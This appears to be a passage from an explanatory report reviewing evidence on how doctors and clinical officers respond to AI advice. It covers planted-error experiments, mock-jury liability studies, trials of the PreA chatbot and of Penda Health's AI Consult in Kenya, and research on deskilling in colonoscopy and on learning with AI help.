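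Surprisingly, the trainees resisted wrong advice well, while the experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did not. The trainees may have done better because they worked from written reports instead of mammograms. A written report already describes the important features, so anyone who knows that a lump with jagged edges is suspicious can see that a low estimate must be wrong. With a real mammogram, the radiologist has to decide whether the edges are jagged, and a suggestion can influence that decision. The trainee study also had only ten people in each group, and its right answers were the joint opinion of two radiologists, since invented patients have no biopsy results.

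*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a 2023 experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. The experiment compared their choices when they saw no extra information, other doctors' prescriptions, an AI's suggestion, or an AI's suggestion with an explanation. The AI's suggestions significantly changed the doses, and the doctors' experience made no detectable difference to how much they were influenced. Explanations added no further influence, even among doctors who said they found them useful. The experiment measured how far doctors moved towards the AI's dose, and such a move is not necessarily a mistake.

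### Hard checks, heavy workloads and fluent wording

People are more likely to accept an AI's answer when it is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues and helps explain why inexperience matters. When an AI confuses two diseases, a specialist may need only a few seconds to see the mistake, while a trainee has to look up both.

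The evidence that workload affects checking is surprisingly weak. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, which should make people less likely to check. But Lyell and colleagues found no effect of workload in their prescribing experiment. Although busy doctors have less chance to check, giving them more time does not ensure that they will. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case, several times as long as many real consultations last, and wrong advice still misled them.

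Language models may add a new problem, because they can defend a wrong answer in confident, well-organised prose. NEJM Clinician calls this a "fluency trap". The idea is plausible, but Sánchez treats it as an untested concern. Many of the planted errors misled experts without persuasive prose. Dratsch's radiologists saw a suggested grade, and the doctors treating the imaginary disease saw only a label. To measure the effect of fluency, researchers would have to give some doctors a wrong diagnosis in polished wording and others the same diagnosis in plain wording. The false ALS diagnosis may have persuaded people mainly because it cited a test result, which would be misleading however clumsily the AI described it.

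### The legal risk of disagreeing

A doctor who suspects that the AI is wrong may still have a legal reason to go along with it. Bettelheim's Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) reports on research with mock juries. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the main experiment, which Michael Bernstein led. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient.

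In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI. When an AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, a small difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed, 72.9% sided with the patient. In the lung-cancer case, 78.7% did when the radiologist disagreed with the AI.

Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew how often the AI made mistakes. In the version where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, but only a third did when they were told how often the AI was wrong when it cleared a scan. Bernstein thinks people are less forgiving of a doctor who contradicts AI because they often assume it gets everything right.

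The order of work also affects how jurors see the doctor. In a later study by some of the same researchers, nearly 300 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found the radiologist at fault for reading the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The patient's injury was the same in both versions. Recording an independent judgment may therefore protect doctors in court even when it doesn't make them more accurate, although reading every scan twice takes time.

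In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors to judge a doctor's treatment of a patient who had ovarian cancer and came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. The study included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts generally leave the decision to a jury.

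The American adults rated how reasonable the decision was on a seven-point scale.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Either dose seemed 0.42 points more reasonable if the AI had recommended it. The German doctors also judged the unusual dose more harshly when their colleague had given it against the AI's advice. But when the AI recommended the unusual dose, participants in all three groups thought it about equally reasonable to accept or reject the advice, perhaps because a doctor who rejected it was following standard practice.

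All these results come from surveys. A difference of less than half a point might never change the verdict in a real trial, which has lawyers, expert witnesses and a jury that discusses the case. Bettelheim also reports that there are few legal precedents.

If real jurors do react this way, doctors have a reason to accept an AI's warnings even when they think the warnings are false. The AI was right about both the brain bleed and the lung cancer, but a doctor deciding whether to dismiss a warning doesn't yet know whether it is right. If she acts on a false alarm, her patient has an unnecessary scan, which seldom leads to a lawsuit. If she dismisses a true warning, she may have to defend herself in court. Bernstein worries that this pressure would lead to extra tests. Doctors have much less reason to accept an AI's assurance that a scan is normal, because the safest response to their own doubts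 is to order another test.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws might make doctors more willing to overrule an AI, but could also give them less reason to check its advice if the laws protected doctors who followed it without thinking.

### A chatbot that left no trace in doctors' notes

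The most reassuring evidence comes from two medical centres in western China, where Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*). Before seeing the specialist, one group of patients answered PreA's questions alone and a second group did so with help from staff, which took about three and a half minutes. PreA then wrote a report with the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialist read for about 15 seconds. For the third group, the specialist received only the patient's age and sex.

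Consultations took 3.14 minutes on average when patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes when they had not used it. To find out whether doctors were simply adopting PreA's conclusions, the researchers took 876 sets of clinical notes and trained a program to recognise which ones came from patients who had used it. They measured its success with a score called F1:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

P is the share of notes the program attributed to PreA patients that really were theirs, and R is the share of PreA patients' notes that it identified. The program's F1 was 0.57, no better than tossing a coin for each note. Since 576 of the 876 notes came from PreA patients, a coin toss would give a P of about 0.66 and an R of 0.5, which also produces an F1 of 0.57. The researchers also compared the notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment separately, and found no significant differences.

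Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that doctors were not directly adopting the AI's content. It does suggest that PreA did not change doctors' notes in any consistent way. But doctors saw the report on the patient's phone, an arrangement meant to stop them from pasting it into their notes. Many notes also had blank sections, which limits what any comparison could detect.

The result provides little evidence about whether doctors would notice a wrong diagnosis, because the researchers did not plant errors or separately examine the cases where PreA was wrong. If its diagnosis was wrong for 5% of patients and doctors accepted half of those mistakes, about 14 of the 576 notes would contain an error from PreA, too few for the program to learn to recognise. When PreA was right, a doctor who accepted its diagnosis without thinking would write much the same note as one who had reached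 it independently.

Other results from the trial suggest that PreA did influence doctors. Of the 72 doctors who found it useful for making decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. Its diagnoses also agreed with the doctors' notes about two-thirds of the time, and most of the remaining notes had no diagnosis to compare. Doctors may have deferred to PreA in some of these cases and reached the same sound diagnosis on their own in others. The researchers could have distinguished deference from independent agreement by also running PreA for patients in the third group and hiding its report from the doctor, as Cusacovich and colleagues did with their assistant in Madrid.

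### How artificial error rates affect the results

The experiments with planted errors show what experts do when the AI is wrong, but they make it wrong far more often than a useful product would be. The AI was wrong in 30% of cases for Dratsch's radiologists and in about half for the breast-imaging trainees. Half of the doctors in Pakistan had flawed advice available in three of six cases.

Suppose that right advice raises a doctor's accuracy by five points and wrong advice lowers it by 30. If half the advice is wrong, the AI makes her 12.5 points less accurate overall. If 2% is wrong, it makes her 4.3 points more accurate. With these invented figures, the AI does more good than harm as long as its error rate stays below:

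5 ÷ (5 + 30) ≈ 14%

The same doctor could therefore look dangerously dependent on AI in an experiment and benefit from it at work.

The drop in accuracy may also depend on how often the AI is wrong. Someone who sees a mistake in every second case has many chances to become suspicious, but a doctor whose AI is wrong once in 50 cases may stop checking its advice, much as recruiters with a better AI read job applications less carefully. If so, experiments with frequent errors exaggerate how often bad advice does harm, but they may underestimate how readily experts accept it.

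Planted errors may also be unlike the mistakes AI makes on its own. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* tested real models with doctors who used reports to sort fatty deposits in the neck arteries into types. Junior doctors got 33 of 800 classifications (4.1%) right alone but wrong with AI. Some of those changes might have happened anyway, since people do not always give the same answer twice. With help from DeepSeek-R1, their most common error fell from 88 cases to 21, so the AI prevented more mistakes of that one kind than it seems to have caused altogether.

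The mistakes that appeared with AI were mostly in borderline cases, where the report was ambiguous or the deposit had features of two types. A doctor can reject an AI's diagnosis of ALS if she notices that nobody did the test it cites. A borderline classification may contain no such clue, so an expert could check the AI's answer carefully and still miss the error.

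## What happened when an AI checker was tested in Kenyan clinics

Experiments with planted errors show how experts respond to bad advice, but not whether patients do better when an AI that is usually right checks real decisions. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and has built a checker called AI Consult. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a one-year supervised internship and usually treats them without a doctor.

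### From a button to a background check

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, was a button that officers could click for a second opinion. They chose a type of feedback and read what the language model GPT-4o had written. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. In an interview for *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics* (Park, 2025), Penda's chief medical officer, Robert Korom, said use went no higher because officers did not always have time to read the text and often felt they didn't need the help.

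Officers who did press the button were not good at telling good advice from bad. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which officers had used the button. Officers at least partly adopted 58% of the advice that the reviewers considered harmful, but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Harmful advice appeared in only 8% of visits, so officers still adopted more good suggestions (118) than bad ones (67).

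The contrast between 58% and 22% may also be partly an artefact. In most cases that reviewers classed as major safety concerns, the AI had left something out, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment the officer had already chosen. An officer could "adopt" such advice without changing her plan, whereas good advice usually required a change.

### What the officer sees

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, introduced in January 2025, which checks every visit automatically. The officer types the patient's main complaint, her notes, the tests she wants, her diagnosis and the medicines into an electronic record. Each time she finishes a field and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, without the patient's name. The model's instructions include Kenyan guidelines and examples of problems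 of each severity. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the officer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A ringing bell | Nothing, though she can open the advice |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up | Acknowledge it before continuing |

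After a red alert, the officer can change her decision or keep it. If she changes it, the model reads the record again, and the alert may turn yellow or green. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who had diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. The AI flagged the omission, and the officer added anaemia to the diagnosis. The early critiquing systems worked the same way, except that AI Consult covers almost any illness.

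Penda had to experiment with the timing of the checks. In early tests, the model checked the record only when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then she had often explained her plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Checking after each field of the record gave her the advice while she could still change her mind easily. Penda also chose GPT-4o over slower models that reason for longer, because officers would not wait.

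Early versions of the tool raised red alerts about gaps in a patient's history that officers at Penda could not realistically fill, so the designers relaxed the threshold for those alerts to prevent alert fatigue. They kept the red alert for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse. They added the green tick because officers had been pausing in case a warning was still coming.

### Getting officers to act on red alerts

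At the end of January 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. It ran the tool silently for the other half to record the alerts they would have received. During the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so seeing the alerts was making little difference to whether officers fixed the problems flagged.

Penda's managers reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound, and started a campaign to get officers to use them. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached the others and presented cases in which an alert had improved a patient's care. Managers also told each officer how often she left red alerts unresolved and how she ranked against her peers. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

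### Fewer errors in the records

Korom and colleagues then compared the two groups. They report 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, although their figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The physicians scored four parts of each visit from one to five, and a score of one or two counted as an error.

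In the seven weeks after the coaching began, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper also reports how many visits it took to prevent one error, and the two figures together give the underlying error rates. For treatment, the tool prevented one error in every 13.9 visits, so the rate without it was:

(1 ÷ 13.9) ÷ 0.127 ≈ 57%

| Share of visits with an error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
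|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

*Editor's Pick*, a commentary by UCSF CODEX, suggests that these very high error rates and the non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. The physicians also often disagreed with each other. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error was 0.22, on a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect. With errors in about half of visits, they agreed roughly 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Random disagreement would not favour either group, and it tends to hide part of a real difference, but it makes the 57% hard to take literally.

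The coaching makes the result harder to attribute to the AI. During the first month, before the campaign, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Some of the later improvement may have come from officers knowing their managers were watching. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

When Penda's staff phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That gap could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

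### A trial that followed patients for two weeks

A larger effort to measure patients' health began four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis.

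The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Pairs of Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%). Adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below one means the odds of treatment failure were lower with the tool, but the interval includes one, so the result could be due to chance.

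The family physicians also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and rated officers with the tool higher. These officers' odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times those of officers without the tool for the diagnosis and 1.71 times for the treatment plan. The trial recorded 33 hospital admissions and deaths, and reviewers attributed none to the AI. That is reassuring about common harms, but the trial was too small to rule out rare ones.

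### Why the adjusted result favours the tool

Without adjustment, the result points slightly the other way. The odds are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not, so the unadjusted odds ratio is:

(102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) ≈ 1.08

Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but a likely cause is that the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. The researchers assigned the tool to officers rather than to individual patients, and the officers who had it were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the figures were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, a group with more patients from those clinics will look worse regardless of the tool's effect.

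An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 failed (3%) | 16 of 400 failed (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 failed (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 failed (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 failed (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 failed (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the combined figures make it look harmful because most of the patients treated with it were at the clinic where failures are common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion. The trial's adjustment does something similar and also allows for differences between officers, so one busy officer with an unusual failure rate has less influence on the result.

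The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is still uncertain. The trial's estimate of the effect ranges from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) described the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. A listener could easily conclude that fewer patients in the AI group had treatment failures, when slightly more did.

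### A thousand red alerts

The family physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the AI's advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The physicians then judged each officer's decision about how far to follow the advice. They thought 71.6% of these decisions were unjustified.

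| What the officer did | Cases | Decisions the physicians thought justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

Most of the unjustified decisions came from officers who had done part of what the AI suggested, such as adding a missing test but keeping a drug that the AI had flagged. In fewer than a quarter of these cases, the officer dismissed the warning and carried on. On this evidence, the officers were not overreliant on the AI either, since they rejected far more good advice than they accepted bad advice.

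The physicians may have judged the officers too harshly because they worked from the records. An officer might have had a reason she did not write down, such as a patient who could not afford the test. Advice can also be safe and appropriate without being important. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that the recommendations are seldom wrong but that she finds them helpful only about half the time.

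### Why patients may have done no better

The simplest explanation is that treatment failures were too rare for the trial to detect a realistic improvement. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a failure rate of 2% and chose a sample large enough to detect a fall to 1%. Few tools could halve failures by commenting on an officer's notes. If errors caused every failure and AI Consult prevented 13% of them, matching the fall in treatment errors in the earlier study, the failure rate would drop from 2% to 1.74%. Under the trial's other assumptions, detecting that drop would take about 140,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, gave Michigan Public a similar figure, 139,000.

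The two studies therefore do not contradict each other, because both a 13% fall in failures and no effect are well within the trial's confidence interval.

Many of the errors may also have made no difference to the patient within two weeks. About 60% of patients in the trial had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up whatever the officer prescribes. Physicians had found treatment errors in 57% of visits without the tool, yet only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Even if errors caused all of these failures, about 96% of errors did not lead to a failure that anyone noticed within two weeks.

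Some benefits would take longer to appear. Njeri described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She was about to diagnose a cold and send him home when she got a yellow alert to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had missed it, the cold would probably have cleared up, and his case might have counted as a success at a phone call 14 days later.

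Better care can look worse on some measures. Korom and colleagues found that patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). People who expect an antibiotic may be dissatisfied when they don't get one. If some of them return to the clinic still with symptoms, a tool that prevents needless prescriptions could increase the number of recorded treatment failures.

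Ignored alerts probably also reduced the benefit. The trial gave officers no extra incentives to act on the advice, and in the earlier study, the tool had little effect until managers began coaching. In that study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the AI issued several red alerts recommending oxygen. It is unclear whether the officer saw them, because the pop-ups were not yet reliable. But officers in the trial followed most red alerts at least in part, so ignored alerts can't be the whole explanation.

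More troublingly, the tool may have improved the records more than the care. The physicians in both studies judged quality by reading what officers had written, and AI Consult prompts officers to write more. By the end of the first study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Errors in history-taking fell the most, and these can include questions the officer asked but didn't write down. Over the same period, the share of visits in which the model's first check raised a red alert dropped from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool. Those officers may have become better clinicians or learned to write notes that avoid alerts.

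Korom and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4.1 rate the visits. Its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as the checker, so it may overrate records that the checker influenced.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Nigeria that tested whether ratings based on records can be trusted. Community health workers at two clinics examined patients and wrote care plans, then revised the plans after feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, and rated both versions of each plan without being told which was which. For 59 of the patients, academic doctors who had only the records also rated the plans.

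| Who rated the plans | Patients | Plans with an error before AI feedback | Change after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors who read the records | 59 | 63% | 16 points fewer |
| Doctors who had examined the same patients | 59 | 93% | 4 points fewer (could be chance) |
| Doctors who had examined the patients, wider sample | 450 | 64% | 1 point fewer (could be chance) |

The health workers said that the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, but laboratory tests did not support this. After the AI's feedback, the workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, and only one of each came back positive.

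Penda's officers have more training than the Nigerian health workers, and their tool had been through more rounds of redesign, so the Nigerian result may not apply to Penda. Penda's officers also seem to have changed some of what they did, as well as what they wrote. In the trial, spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, which cost four cents per patient to run. But the share of feverish patients who received antibiotics was similar, at 76% with the tool and 79% without it.

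The academic doctors in Nigeria may also have noticed a benefit that the others undervalued. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, which the AI had prompted the health workers to address. The doctors who met these patients may have cared more about the complaint that brought them in, or doubted that they would keep taking the tablets. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later, so a two-week trial could not measure that benefit, but it could measure whether officers found more cases. Officers in the Kenyan trial did not find more with the tool. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults with it and 5.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

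## Whether AI assistance weakens experts' own skills

Penda's officers may have become better clinicians by using AI Consult, but people can also get worse at a task when a machine helps them. This matters wherever experts make the final decision, because they have to be able to judge a case without the AI.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can weaken operators' skills in her 1983 paper on industrial automation, *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators have to watch the machine, which is exhausting, and take over when something goes wrong. They therefore get the hardest cases, but no longer do the routine work that kept them in practice. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before. She also pointed out that former manual operators were running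 the automated plants of her day, and that the next generation would not have their experience.

An expert can lose a skill she once had, which is deskilling in the strict sense. A trainee who always works with AI may never acquire the skill. Someone who has the skill may also try less hard because she expects the AI to catch what she misses. These differences matter because an expert who has only relaxed may recover quickly once the help is gone, while someone who never learned the skill would still have to learn it.

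### Doctors who used AI to find growths in the bowel

The best-known evidence of deskilling among doctors comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the screen while the doctor worked. The centres used it on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare doctors' unaided work before and after they got used to it. The 19 doctors had about 28 years' experience on average.

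| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The six-point fall in unaided detection was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points), and adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove it. Detection with the AI on was also lower than before the AI was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the doctors had lost some skill and the AI made up for only part of the loss. But anything else that changed in those months could also have lowered both detection rates.

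The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three, after Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres gave the freed-up appointments to people on their waiting lists. These extra patients took the place of people who would have come for screening, so the doctors were not necessarily busier. But patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas.

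Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspects that the adjustments did not remove all the differences between the two groups of patients. She also notes that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they look for growths. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which would happen if their early figures were partly luck. Budzyń and colleagues have since described their study as hypothesis-generating, and Sánchez calls the finding a signal rather than a demonstrated result.

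*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
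| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did detectably worse after it stopped using AI than before it started. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may be temporary, because researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work during a period when the doctors were still using AI on other days. If so, the doctors had probably relaxed rather than lost a skill.

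The Norwegian study does not rule out deskilling, though. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. These doctors also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of colonoscopy experience in the last phase than in the first, and what they learned could have hidden a loss of skill.

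A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in doctors' unaided detection after they started using AI. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal, but doctors' skills can change for many other reasons over three years.

### Trying less hard

There is some direct evidence that people relax when they have help. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the colonoscopy screen when the AI was on, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

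The habit may continue for a while after the help ends. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems to solve, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. Those with GPT-5 could get the right answer just by typing "answer?" After about a dozen problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more.

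In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of these last problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The researchers fixed this in a second experiment with 585 people. This time, people who had used the AI solved 71% of the problems and the others solved 77%, a smaller but still statistically significant difference. They skipped 10% and 7% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

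In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the last problems, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The two groups that used AI had done about equally well on a test at the start, but they chose how to use it, so they may have differed in other ways.

Participants also had little reason to persist, because their pay did not depend on their answers and they could skip problems without penalty. A doctor whose AI stops working still has a patient to treat, so she is much less likely to give up.

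Making help easier to get may make this problem worse. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people used AI more when it was easier to access, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. Some of them may have asked because they found the puzzles harder, but the result suggests that effortless help could do harm that appears only later.

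### Never learning the skill

Even experienced people have to keep learning, and AI can hinder that. In an experiment at Anthropic described in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

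Programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% gap, or two grades. They did not finish significantly faster either. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill programmers need to check what an AI has written. The programmers with AI probably did worse on these questions because they had less practice. They typically ran into only one error during the tasks, while those without AI typically ran into three and had to fix them.

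How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| What the programmer did | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
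| Asked questions at first, then let the AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the AI check or fix the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are tiny, and people who were curious about Trio may have asked better questions and also learned more. The experiment also took about an hour. The programmers were told to work as fast as possible for a flat fee, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job.

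In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a much larger test with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had either a plain GPT-4 chatbot or a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints but not answers.

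| Compared with books and notes only | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

The exam was hard, and students without AI averaged 32 out of 100, so the 17% loss amounts to about five marks. The most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?" Its answers were right only about half the time, but Bastani and colleagues found little sign that its mistakes explained the lower exam scores. They think the students relied on the chatbot instead of practicing.

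The tutor gave hints instead of answers, but its instructions also contained the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, so the hints may not be the only reason it prevented a loss in exam performance. Students who used the tutor did more than twice as well in practice as those who used books, but no better in the exam.

Neither experiment shows that experts lose skills they already have. The experiments are more relevant to trainees and to experts who have to learn a new drug, law or programming tool.

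### Whether going first protects the expert's skill

Experts should get more practice from an AI that comments only after they have answered than from one that answers first. The US health research agency AHRQ describes a "generation effect", in which people remember information better if they produce it themselves than if they read it. But experts who answer first may not learn anything from the AI's comments.

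Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this by asking people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Every fact came up three times. The first question measured what people already knew, the second came with help from a simulated AI, and the third measured what they had learned. If a person's share of correct answers rose, the score for learning was:

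learning = (share correct at the end − share correct at the start) ÷ (1 − share correct at the start)

Someone who went from 50% to 75% would score 0.5, because that is half the possible improvement. The researchers compared each kind of help with only telling people whether their answer was right.

| Help from the AI | Learning with this help | Learning when told only right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
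| Recommendation and explanation before answering | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation after answering | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation helped them learn. The researchers repeated the experiment and got the same result. People who read that avocados are a significant source of fat still had to work out which meal to choose. The finding supports the idea behind evaluative AI, although people who enjoy thinking hard learned more from the explanations than others did, as with forcing functions.

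Giving their own answer before seeing the AI's did not help people learn, perhaps because they then simply accepted or rejected the AI's answer. In the same experiment, people scored 0.35 when they answered without AI and were then told whether they were right and given the same explanation. A doctor can learn whether they were right from a laboratory result, but not from an AI that might be wrong. Hospitals that tell doctors how their cases turned out, so that they learn when to trust the AI, might also help them keep learning medicine.

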